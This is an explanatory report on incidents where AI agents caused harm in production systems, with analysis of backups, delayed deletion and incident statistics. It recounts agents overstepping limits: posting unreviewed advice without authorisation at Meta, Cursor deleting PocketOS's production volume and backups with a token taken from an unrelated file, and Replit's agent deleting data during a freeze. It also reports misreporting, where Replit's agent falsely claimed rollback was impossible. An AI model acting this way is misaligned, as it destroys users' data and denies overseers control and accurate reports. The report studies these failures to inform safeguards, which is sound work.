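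Meta's claim that the agent took no other action is compatible with The Information's account, but posting the answer was itself an action. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer using it, that engineer could have read it before anyone relied on it, though they might have missed the error too. The unauthorised post removed a check that would have taken very little effort, and put unreviewed advice where employees go for help from colleagues.

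### From an old page to a live change

Wrong advice can get past safeguards that would catch a slip such as a typo. Suppose the invented online shop from the first section used to run its checkout on 100 small servers, each receiving about 15 requests a second. Years ago, somebody wrote on the internal wiki that each server's limit should be 30. The shop now has ten large servers, each receiving 150 requests a second with a limit of 200, but nobody has updated the page. An engineer asks an agent why checkout is slow and what the limit should be.

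The agent searches the shop's documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The search ranks passages higher when they match the question, and the old page matches very well because it is about exactly this setting. Unless the search also considers age, or someone has marked the page obsolete, the old page may rank above newer material that mentions the limit only in passing.

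The model then turns the passage into advice. It might reply that the recommended limit is 30 and that lowering it will protect the servers from overload. This sounds sensible, but the model added the reason itself, since the page gave only a number. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that its tool also derived its advice from the wiki rather than copying it. If so, the inference may have introduced some of the error, and correcting the page would fix only part of the problem. Wharton describes the result as "confident but incorrect advice" based on a misinterpretation of stale documentation. This is plausible, but Amazon has not described the tone of the advice or said that the tool misread the page.

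An engineer who relies on an agent's answer loses the record of where the information came from. Somebody who opened the source page might notice that it was last edited six years ago, that its author has left, or that it mentions 100 servers. The agent's answer can leave out all of this, and it reads the same whether a team maintains the page or everybody has forgotten it.

Finally, the engineer sets the limit to 30, and every server starts refusing 120 of its 150 requests a second. This mistake is harder for a colleague to spot than the one in the earlier example, where the engineer typed 30 instead of 300 and the edit contradicted the proposal to "raise the limit". Here the edit matches the proposal, which is to lower the limit to the recommended 30. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to know how much traffic the servers receive or ask where the recommendation came from.

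An automated check that rejects any limit below current traffic would work equally well in both cases, because it compares the new limit with actual traffic and doesn't depend on what the engineer believes.

Only parts of this sequence are on record for the real incidents. Amazon has confirmed that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent took from an outdated source. At Meta, it is well established that an agent gave a wrong answer and an employee acted on it, but nobody has explained where the error came from. Futurism attributes it partly to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, but its only evidence is that the answer was inaccurate. The agent might equally have relied on an old document or given advice that was correct for a different system.

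Amazon's defenders could object that the root cause was an outdated wiki, and that the AI tool only passed on its contents. An engineer who found the same page through an ordinary search might have made the same change. Amazon's remedy fits this diagnosis, since the company says it has updated its internal guidance.

The objection is partly right, but the tool can still make such a mistake more likely. It can leave out clues that would have warned a careful reader. It can also spread a bad page's errors to more people, because a page that hardly anyone opens may influence the answer to every related question employees ask. How much this matters depends on the tool's design. An agent could compare the dates of several pages or check a recommendation against the live settings more thoroughly than most people would.

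Wharton's article recommends forcing agents to cite up-to-date sources. A citation would help only those who open it, and busy engineers may not. If the tool displayed the date of the source's last edit beside the advice, engineers wouldn't have to open the source to check its age. Neither measure would reveal errors that remain on a recently edited page.

The problem may be worse at large companies. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, told Nolan that these companies have a lot of old code with little documentation, and less information for an AI tool to search. Loker has a commercial interest in the subject, but his observation fits Amazon's account of its own incident.

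### What the human presence was worth

Human oversight failed in both incidents, even though each had a human in the loop in the strict sense. Neither agent acted too fast for the employee to stop it, and each employee could have prevented the harm by not acting on the advice.

Human review may still be valuable despite these failures, because the bad advice that engineers reject doesn't cause incidents. Suppose AI tools give a company's engineers 1,000 pieces of dangerous advice in a year and the engineers reject 990. The public might hear about one or two of the other ten and nothing about the rejections. Loker told Nolan about AI-written code that CodeRabbit didn't release. The code looked valid but rested on faulty assumptions about the company's system, and releasing it would have taken down the company's database. Neither Amazon nor Meta has published figures for advice that its engineers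 rejected, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the dangerous advice they catch.

The incidents suggest that people are likely to be worst at catching wrong advice on subjects they don't know, which are the subjects they tend to ask about. The problem in the Cost Explorer outage was different, because the engineer misunderstood their own permissions. An engineer who follows wrong advice may know exactly what they are changing and which system it will affect, and be wrong only about whether the change is a good idea.

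An engineer could check the agent's answer independently, but if that takes twenty minutes and the advice saved fifteen, the tool has made the work slower. An employee under pressure to work faster with AI therefore has a reason to check less. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, and it concerns code rather than advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Researchers' experiments on reviewers' errors give better evidence of it than either incident.

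In their explanations, the companies assume that the person should have caught the error. Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, argues that this is unfair. In his view, Amazon has cut staff and pressed the rest to use AI, and now blames them for supervising it badly. He is a sharp critic with no inside knowledge of the outages, but his argument doesn't depend on any. An employer that provides a tool and encourages its use gives employees a reason to trust it, and shares responsibility when that trust is misplaced.

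Employers have always expected engineers to judge advice from colleagues, manuals and strangers on the internet before changing a live system, and it is reasonable to hold them responsible for judging an agent's advice too. The case for this is weaker when the advice comes from the company's own tool and draws on the company's own wiki, as it did at Amazon, because an engineer would normally treat such advice as closer to official guidance than to a stranger's opinion.

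Whoever deserves the blame, the employees had permission to make the change, which the AI tools may have lacked. An agent that can only read documents and write answers can still cause an outage if an employee acts on its wrong advice. As with the shop's mistyped limit, least privilege is little help when making the change is part of the employee's job.

Investigators can also find it hard to trace the agent's part in an incident, because the logs may record only the employee's actions. At Meta, the agent had posted its answer on a forum, where colleagues could read it later. If it had given the same advice in a private chat, the connection might have gone unnoticed unless the employee mentioned it or somebody thought to look.

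## Deletion, backups and recovery

Amazon restored Cost Explorer and its store within a day, and no public account of those outages mentions permanently lost data. Restoring data is harder than restarting a service, because rollback alone can't bring back a deleted record. After an agent deletes data, recovery depends on where the company keeps its copies and which people or systems can erase them.

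The best evidence on recovery comes from small firms, because large companies publish little about how they recover. In July 2025 an agent deleted the database of an entrepreneur's project on the coding platform Replit, and in April 2026 another deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software business. The people affected in both cases publicly described the loss and the recovery, which Amazon has not done for the Cost Explorer incident.

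### How much data, and how long

Companies plan for recovery by setting two limits. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the company may lose, expressed as a length of time. The recovery time objective is how long restoration may take. Frequent backups cost money, so a personal blog might set its recovery point objective at a week, while a bank might set it at a few seconds.

Suppose the invented online shop backs up its order database every midnight and takes 50 orders an hour. At 8 pm an agent deletes the database. The last backup is 20 hours old, so the shop loses 20 hours of data, including the records of 1,000 paid orders. If restoring the backup takes three hours, the shop is down until at least 11 pm. If the agent had deleted the database just before midnight, the shop would have lost almost 24 hours of data, so daily backups can't meet a recovery point objective of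 four hours, however smoothly the restoration goes.

The agent acts with a token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. If the token that gives it access to the live data can also erase the backups, the shop may lose every order it has ever taken. The backups would still protect the shop against a broken disk, but not against a mistake by any person or program holding that token. Some systems automatically delete backups along with the data they belong to, so a single mistaken deletion can destroy both.

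### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the sequence a day later:

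1. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking anyone, set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
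4. It sent Railway a single command with the token attached. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it instructions, accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

Kiro reportedly worked with permissions it inherited from its engineer. Cursor went further by using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Railway and Crane give the same account of the command and the token, and both say that nobody told Cursor to delete a database.

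When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Press reports widely quoted this "confession", but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model generates such an explanation after the event and it may not match what led to the command.

The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it and got its customers working again, but without three months of reservations and sign-ups. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database but still in the payment system, which kept billing them.

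More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) calls this a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was how long Crane had waited for an answer. PocketOS was already running on the old backup by the time he wrote. Its recovery time was fairly short, but the backup was months older than any reasonable recovery point would allow.

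### What Railway recovered

Crane got the data back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of the two connecting (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane published his post, which millions of people saw, before the recovery, so anyone who read only the post would think PocketOS had lost three months of records for good.

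The technical work apparently took half an hour out of two days. Most of the rest went on establishing that recovery was possible and reaching someone who could do it. It isn't clear why that took so long. Crane wrote that he had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes, and quoted Cooper's reply, but later praised Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out". Cooper may have seen the first message without realising that the customer still had no data.

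Railway published its explanation the following week in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as fires and hardware failures, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command also made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. The post implies that Railway used the disaster backups to restore PocketOS's data, but doesn't explicitly say so.

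Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion easy to reverse, but it didn't cover deletions through the API, which took effect immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their projects, had 48 hours to undo it.

Railway's staff knew before the PocketOS deletion that the 48-hour window did not cover volumes deleted through the API. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer wrote on the company's support forum that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command, and asked whether Railway had any backup of its own (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The customer described the mistake as their own and mentioned no agent, which supports Amazon's general point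 that people can do this kind of damage too.

That reply is hard to explain if disaster backups cover everyone. The employee may not have known about them, or they may not have covered that volume. Either way, PocketOS's recovery looks more like special help for a customer whose complaint had gone viral than a service that Railway's customers could rely on.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers narrower ones, including tokens limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that the right choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Both are partly right, because the narrower tokens he lists limit which projects or environments a program can act in, but PocketOS needed one that limited which actions it could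 take, such as only managing domains.

### The earlier deletion on Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent in ordinary language. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, on the ninth day the agent deleted a database holding 1,206 executive records and nearly as many company profiles, despite eleven earlier warnings in capital letters.

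Those warnings were only text in a conversation, so the agent could still change and delete data in the database. SaaStr found that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. A freeze that withdrew the agent's write access would have worked whether or not the agent followed instructions. Replit also used one database for both the test and live versions of the application, so a command run during development could destroy live records.

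Lemkin asked the agent whether he could roll back the database, and he nearly lost the data a second time because it told him that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway and the rollback worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. He later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim had he known what he had since learned.

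The Stack was unsympathetic, pointing out that Replit's introductory documentation already explained how to restore an application and its database to an earlier checkpoint. It also doubted that a project built in days to try out a tool should be called "production". That is a reasonable objection to the more dramatic headlines, since nobody has shown that outside customers depended on the application. But it doesn't excuse the agent's false answer about recovery. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which made it a poor source of advice on recovery.

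Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and over the following weekend the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes that feature as a beta release. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to its documentation and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr judged that the separation would have prevented the deletion, but that Replit still had no true freeze. Since December 2025, according to Replit, the separation has gone further, with development databases running on its own infrastructure and production databases on that of another provider, Neon.

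### Do these cases apply to larger companies?

Neither case provides much evidence about how often large companies lose data to agents or how well they recover. PocketOS was small, and so was its supplier, Railway, which had 35 staff for three million users in May 2026, according to Latent Space's *Railway*. A company such as Amazon has engineers on duty around the clock and doesn't need to reach a supplier's chief executive on social media before it can start restoring data. It is also more likely to have a dedicated backup team.

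Data can be lost the same way at a large company. Once a control plane accepts a valid credential, it will carry out a deletion, and any backups within that credential's reach are exposed too. Prisma, which sells database software, links to a report of an agent deleting a database on AWS's managed service along with its snapshots, the stored copies of its earlier states. Large companies use the same kinds of service, though usually with more layers of protection.

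Size makes recovery harder in one respect. PocketOS had to reconcile one restored database with one payment system, and Crane expected that to take weeks. A large retailer has many databases that refer to one another. If engineers restore the orders to last night's state but leave payments and deliveries as they are today, the records contradict each other, and somebody has to work out which are right.

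### Making deletion slow

Delayed deletion is the cheapest protection in these cases. When a person or program asks to delete something, the system takes it out of use at once but waits before erasing it. Suppose the shop's database provider waits 72 hours, and the agent deletes the database at 8 pm, in nine seconds. Checkout still fails immediately, because the database is out of use. But an engineer can cancel the deletion at any time in those 72 hours and restore the database as it was at 8 pm, with all 1,000 of the day's orders.

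The length of the delay matters most for data that nobody uses every day. If an agent deletes an archive at 6 pm on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before most staff return, while a 72-hour delay lasts until Monday evening. Neither delay protects the data if the agent can use the same token to request the deletion and skip the delay.

Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API and to backups. *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026) shows the usual recovery process. After this customer accidentally deleted a volume on 5 May, an automated reply explained that Railway had emailed a link for restoring it within 48 hours.

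Abdelwahab claims that the change means "this issue can't happen moving forward", but that is true only of deleted volumes. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer reports that a command inside the database destroyed its tables but left the volume intact. The customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The accepted answer on the forum was that Railway's safeguards cover volume deletion but not valid commands that a user runs within a volume, and that Railway couldn't help unless the customer had their own backups.

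An agent that holds the database password can therefore do as much damage as one that holds the provider's token, and the delay won't help. For the shop's deletion at 8 pm, the possibilities are:

| What the agent does | Daily backups it can also erase | Daily backups it can't reach | 72-hour delay on deleting volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the volume | The shop may lose everything | The shop loses 20 hours of orders | The shop loses no stored orders |
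| Empties the tables inside it | The shop loses 20 hours, or everything if the agent erases the backups too | The shop loses 20 hours of orders | No help |

### Keeping a copy out of reach

Independent backups protect against both kinds of deletion, as long as no single credential can damage both the live data and the copy. Keeping the copy in a second building is not enough if the same token gives access to both. The shop could keep its backups in a separate account and give the backup program read-only access to the live database. The agent's token then couldn't erase the backups, and the backup program's login couldn't harm the live data.

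Railway's standard customer backups are less independent than this. The company's *Backups* page explains that they share unchanged data with the live volume, which makes them cheap, and that customers can restore them only into the same project and environment. The page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Such backups are convenient for undoing a bad change but a poor choice as the only copy.

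How long a company keeps its backups also matters. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, which is long enough when a database disappears and people notice right away. But an agent might instead write wrong values into a few hundred records. If nobody noticed for ten days, every remaining daily backup would contain the error, and the company would have to restore a weekly or monthly one.

Separate credentials don't reduce the 20 hours of lost orders. The shop would need more frequent backups or a continuous log of changes to do that. Railway describes a recovery method for MySQL, a widely used database program. It keeps full backups and a log of every later change in a separate archive for seven days. An engineer chooses a moment to restore, and the system loads the last full backup from before that moment into a new database, then replays the logged changes up to that point. The original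 database is left untouched. The shop could go back to 7:59 pm and lose a minute of orders. The archive needs its own credentials, or the agent could erase it too.

A backup is only useful if people can restore it when they need it. In a restoration drill, engineers load a recent backup into an isolated system, check that the records are there and time the whole process. They can then compare the measured recovery point and recovery time with the objectives. A drill at PocketOS might have revealed that its only copy outside the volume was three months old. On Replit, one trial rollback would have shown Lemkin that the function worked, without his having to ask the agent.

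When the team behind the UK Ministry of Justice's data catalogue had to restore the service, it found the kind of problems that drills uncover. The team finished within two and a half hours, well within its targets, but discovered that its instructions relied on another team's documentation and that an administrator's password was missing from the shared store. Both problems were trivial to fix afterwards, but either could have delayed recovery by hours in a worse emergency.

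### What a stop button can't do

After reports of agents escaping from tests, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advised companies to consider how quickly they could stop an agent that went wrong, but stopping the agent quickly would not have saved PocketOS's data. Somebody would have had to see the command, understand that the volume held production data and react within nine seconds. Even that might have been too slow, because Railway's own servers did the deleting once it accepted the request, and closing Cursor on an engineer's computer would not have interrupted them.

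A stop button prevents an agent's next command but has no effect on commands that other systems have already carried out. The person who could press it often learns of a mistake by seeing the results. Wang and colleagues observe that Lemkin learned of the deletion after it was complete. To undo a completed action, a company needs a safeguard outside the agent, such as a delay before deletions become permanent or a surviving copy of the data.

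Stopping the agent can still limit the damage. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-technology company Starkey, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Abdelwahab likewise complains that agents tend to carry on after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help. If an agent deletes a database with the third of forty commands, stopping it after the tenth prevents the other thirty from running and might preserve a backup that one of them would have overwritten. The engineer should also cancel the agent's token, which remains valid after the agent stops.

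Stopping an agent partway through a task can make things worse for a while. When an agent deletes and recreates an environment, as Kiro reportedly did, there is a period when the old environment is gone and the new one doesn't exist yet. An engineer who stops the agent then has an outage and an unfinished repair, and must either finish the work by hand or let the agent continue.

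## How often agents cause incidents

The incidents at Amazon, Meta, Replit and PocketOS became public because someone leaked or complained about them, so they are little help in estimating how often agents cause harm. A company deciding how much work to give agents needs to compare how often they cause harm with how often its engineers do.

### Three incidents in 500 changes

To calculate that rate, a company has to count the incidents that agents contributed to and the changes that agents made, and do the same for people. No public account of the incidents at Amazon or Meta includes these counts.

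Suppose the invented online shop releases 10,000 changes in a year. Agents make 500 of them, and three of those cause incidents, a rate of 0.6%. Engineers make the other 9,500, and 37 of those cause incidents, a rate of 0.39%. The agents' changes appear about one and a half times as likely to cause an incident.

Three incidents are too few to support that conclusion. If the agents' true rate were the same as the engineers', 500 changes would cause two incidents in an average year, and three or more in almost one year out of three. The 95% confidence interval for the shop's agents runs from about 0.12% to 1.75%. The method used to calculate this range captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The agents could therefore cause incidents at anywhere from about a third of the engineers' rate to more than four times that rate. With ten times as many changes and the same rates, the interval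 would narrow to roughly 0.40% to 0.86%, which only just excludes the engineers' 0.39%.

Even a clear difference between the incident rates of agents and engineers might arise because the company gives them different kinds of work. Suppose both are equally reliable, causing incidents with 0.2% of their routine changes and 2% of their risky ones. If 22% of the agents' changes were risky but only about 10.5% of the engineers' were, the agents' incident rate would be about 0.6% and the engineers' about 0.39%.

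To calculate an agent's incident rate, a company also has to decide what counts as one change. If the agent issues forty commands to repair a fault, the company could count one change or forty, and counting forty makes the rate forty times lower. Incidents caused by an agent's bad advice are even harder to include in the rate. The engineer who follows the advice makes the change, so the incident belongs among those that agents contributed to, but there is no agent change to count with it.

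The number of incidents can rise even when the incident rate falls. A company that releases 10,000 changes a year, 0.4% of which cause incidents, has 40 incidents. If agents let it release 30,000 changes a year and the rate falls to 0.2%, it has 60.

The difference between the number of errors and the error rate may partly explain why Amazon's statements seem to conflict. Its March briefing note described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025, but the company had said publicly that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. Both could be true if the tools helped engineers make many more changes at the same error rate.

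Outsiders can't check this, and Amazon may struggle to as well. If its logs record an agent's commands as the engineer's, Amazon can't calculate a separate incident rate for agents. Well-labelled company records can support better comparisons. A study of 802 developers, discussed in the next section, used such records and found that the developers' revert rate stayed flat.

### Counting what reaches the public

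Researchers lack company records, so they have to count publicly reported incidents. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University started with all the records that two public collections held on 17 June 2026. The AIAAIC repository, which catalogues incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, had 2,249, and the AI Incident Database had 1,505.

They searched these 3,754 records for 98 products that they had judged to be agents, for entries tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". This gave them 979 records, or 950 once they had removed duplicates. They then checked each candidate against the news reports it cited and rejected 255:

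- 135 did not concern an agent, or described something other than a deployed system, such as a marketing claim.
- 52 involved no actual failure or harm.
- 68 involved harm that arose elsewhere than between the agent and the people using or encountering it, for instance in a dispute over training data.

That left 695 incidents. The screening seems fairly reliable, because two researchers who separately judged the same 50 candidates mostly agreed. But when the team checked 280 of the 2,775 records its search had passed over, it found 23 that belonged in the corpus. If the rest are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents in these two repositories alone.

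The repositories also miss many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 from the AI Incident Database that had "agent" in the title, and found only six incidents in both. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. The second collection includes 30% of the incidents in the first. If it includes the same share of all incidents, its 16 entries imply a total of around 53, while the two collections together list 30. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only six matches, and it is probably too low because both repositories rely on the press and tend to record the same famous cases. It also leaves out incidents that no journalist heard about.

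The corpus covers much more than production incidents at companies. Wang and colleagues classed 453 of the 695 cases as low autonomy, meaning the user was involved in every action the system took. Many of these concern chatbots, and one concerns an Amazon Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 am. In the other 242, the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. These include the Cost Explorer outage and the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, but also a fatal crash in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot and an agent that bought a dozen eggs when its user had only asked where to find cheap ones. The number of production incidents at large companies is therefore probably far below 242.

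Wang and colleagues decline to estimate from these counts how common any failure is in practice. They note that public records may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and events covered in English, and that failures a company catches internally rarely appear. Even the Cost Explorer outage took about two months to reach the press. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so comparing them with the rest partly compares newer systems with older ones.

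In 60 of the incidents, people could see that something was going wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved high autonomy. Nobody knows how many tasks people gave to each kind of system, so these counts don't show that giving agents more freedom makes such failures nine times as likely. More freedom could still contribute to them, because a system that works for longer without a person can finish a harmful action before anyone looks.

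Some collections contain entries that aren't incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *AI-Generated Code Accelerates Cybersecurity Risks as Firms Ship Vulnerable Software* (2026), covers research by the security company Checkmarx, which found that 75% of organisations knowingly release vulnerable code. That may be a real hazard, but a researcher who counted the monitor's entries would be counting a survey as an incident.

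### What the industry surveys measured

Surveys can capture incidents that never make the news, and those published in autumn 2026 reported high incident rates. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that 81% of engineering leaders had told Undo, which sells debugging software, about a recent production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) covered research by Harris Poll for Dataiku, which sells AI platforms. *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (Gravitee, 2026), published by a company that sells software for managing agents, reported that 52% of organisations had had an agent-related security or privacy incident.

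Other surveys from the same year used different definitions. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) covers AI-related production incidents, Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) covers agents that exceed their intended scope, and Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026) covers vulnerabilities in AI-generated code. Dataiku (2026) published its own account of the Harris Poll research.

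| Sponsor | Who answered | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July–August 2026 | A production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools, within six months | 81% |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the US, March 2026 | At least one AI-related production incident | 89% |
| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers in eight countries, July 2026 | An agent that went against company intent, policy or expectations and had an actual impact | 31% overall, 53% in the UK |
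| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, October 2026 | An agent-related security or privacy incident, within a year | 52% |
| Cequence Security | IT and security leaders, published August 2026 | An agent's action outside its intended scope | 65%, made up of 29% with measurable impact and 36% with near misses |
| Aikido | 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers in Europe and the US | A problem caused by vulnerabilities in AI-generated code | 20% serious, 49% minor |

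These figures are shares of organisations or respondents reporting at least one event, so they are weak evidence of how often such events occur. If one AI-assisted change in 1,000 causes an incident, a company making 1,600 such changes in six months has about an 80% chance of having at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, a company making 16,000 changes in that time has the same chance. Undo's 81% is therefore consistent with error rates that differ at least tenfold. Large companies make many changes, so most of these companies would presumably also report an incident linked to code written without AI.

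The percentages also depend heavily on what each sponsor counted. In Aikido's survey, 69% of respondents had a problem and 20% had a serious one. Cequence Security's figure falls from 65% to 29% without near misses, which can help a company improve its safeguards but aren't outages.

"Gone rogue" is a loose description of what Dataiku measured. According to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, the category covered agents that violated business intent, policy or expectations while working within their technical limits. An agent that offered a customer too large a discount would qualify if the discount affected the company's finances, as would one that deleted a database. Across all eight countries, another 48% of respondents said they had caught such behaviour before it had any impact.

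The British figure is also less precise than the headlines suggest. MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control* describes an earlier Dataiku survey in which 75 of the 600 respondents were British chief information officers. If the 2026 survey divided its 685 respondents evenly among countries, about 85 were British, and the true figure for the UK could plausibly lie between 42% and 64%. Even the low end of that range is above the overall 31%, so British respondents probably did report more harm than average, but the true UK figure may not be over half.

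Small changes in a survey's wording can affect its results more than sample size does. In February 2026, Gravitee (2026) reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or data privacy incident in the previous year. In its October survey, 52% of respondents said they'd had one. Agents may have become safer, but the drop could equally come from leaving out suspected incidents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, puts the share of organisations with an agent-related security incident at nearly half. That somewhat supports the lower figure, though it too measures how many organisations had an incident, not how often incidents occur.

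In Gravitee's October survey, 58% of respondents said they had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, more than the 52% who reported a security or privacy incident. The 58% may cover a longer period or include outages that exposed no data, but outsiders can't tell without the full questions.

Survey respondents may not know whether an agent caused an incident. In Gravitee's survey, only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. Dataiku found that 90% of chief information officers believed they could see all their company's agents, while 81% lacked full control over agents that employees had built outside approved systems. Respondents might therefore blame an agent for an outage it didn't cause, or never hear about one it did.

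Better monitoring can also raise the number of reported incidents. Gravitee says financial companies have the strongest controls and the most incidents, at 66%. Agents might cause more trouble at these companies, or the companies may notice more of it. In Dataiku's survey, respondents in the United Arab Emirates were the least likely to report actual impact, at 18%, although companies there were the most likely to run more than 500 agents. Dataiku's chief executive credited those companies with catching bad behaviour early, according to Gulf News, but the share would also be low if respondents were reluctant to admit damage.

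Comparisons between AI-generated and human code are rarer. In *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, most respondents rated AI-generated code as better than human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it shipped. These answers record impressions, and more incidents could simply result from more code. *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (Knowles, 2026) describes a poll of 200 leaders by the debugging company Lightrun, which found that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production. That figure is an estimated share of code, not the share of AI-written changes that cause outages.

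Every company behind these surveys sells something that a worried customer might buy, as Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl* (2026) points out about Dataiku. Several sponsors hired outside polling firms, which makes invented answers unlikely, but sponsors still have an interest in broad definitions and dramatic headlines. The surveys are decent evidence that many technology leaders think AI has contributed to an incident at their company, but they can't establish that agents cause more incidents than the engineers whose work they take over.

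### The outages of November 2026

Even a company with complete records has to decide which incidents to attribute to AI. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and three large American banks within about a week. Many people suspected a common cause. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that US officials looked closely at the outages and ruled out cyberattacks.

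Microsoft's outage came first, on 12 November, and cut off Outlook, Teams and other services for more than 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) describes the company's preliminary findings. In July, Microsoft introduced a defect into the gateway servers that direct its network traffic, and nobody noticed it. In November, a routine transfer of Teams traffic sent more work through those servers when about 14% of their capacity was already unavailable for another reason. As servers stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed too. At worst, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

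Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. This is convincing, because the failure has a detailed explanation that doesn't require an agent. But AI could still have written the faulty code in July. The published findings don't identify who or what wrote it, and nobody has presented evidence that AI did. A researcher would need to know this to classify the outage, and after several months even Microsoft might have trouble establishing how much of a change came from an AI tool.

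The FAA's outage on 13 November stopped takeoffs across the United States, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the outage. Investigators found that old telecommunications equipment had become unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites they were examining. The day after the outage, the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", but investigators had not yet identified the root cause. Some coverage still treated his statement as ruling AI out.

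AI played a clearer but indirect part in the outages at the NSA and the banks. AI models had found thousands of flaws in widely used software, and companies were hurrying to install updates, or patches, to fix them before attackers could exploit them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that badly implemented patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same.

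This evidence is second-hand, from a senator's office and a newspaper's account of what Congress heard. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, supported it in general terms when he said companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before. But he appears to have been describing the week's outages as a group, and his account doesn't match Microsoft's explanation or the FAA's early findings about its router and old equipment. His account is more believable for the NSA and the banks, where others with access to the facts reportedly said the same.

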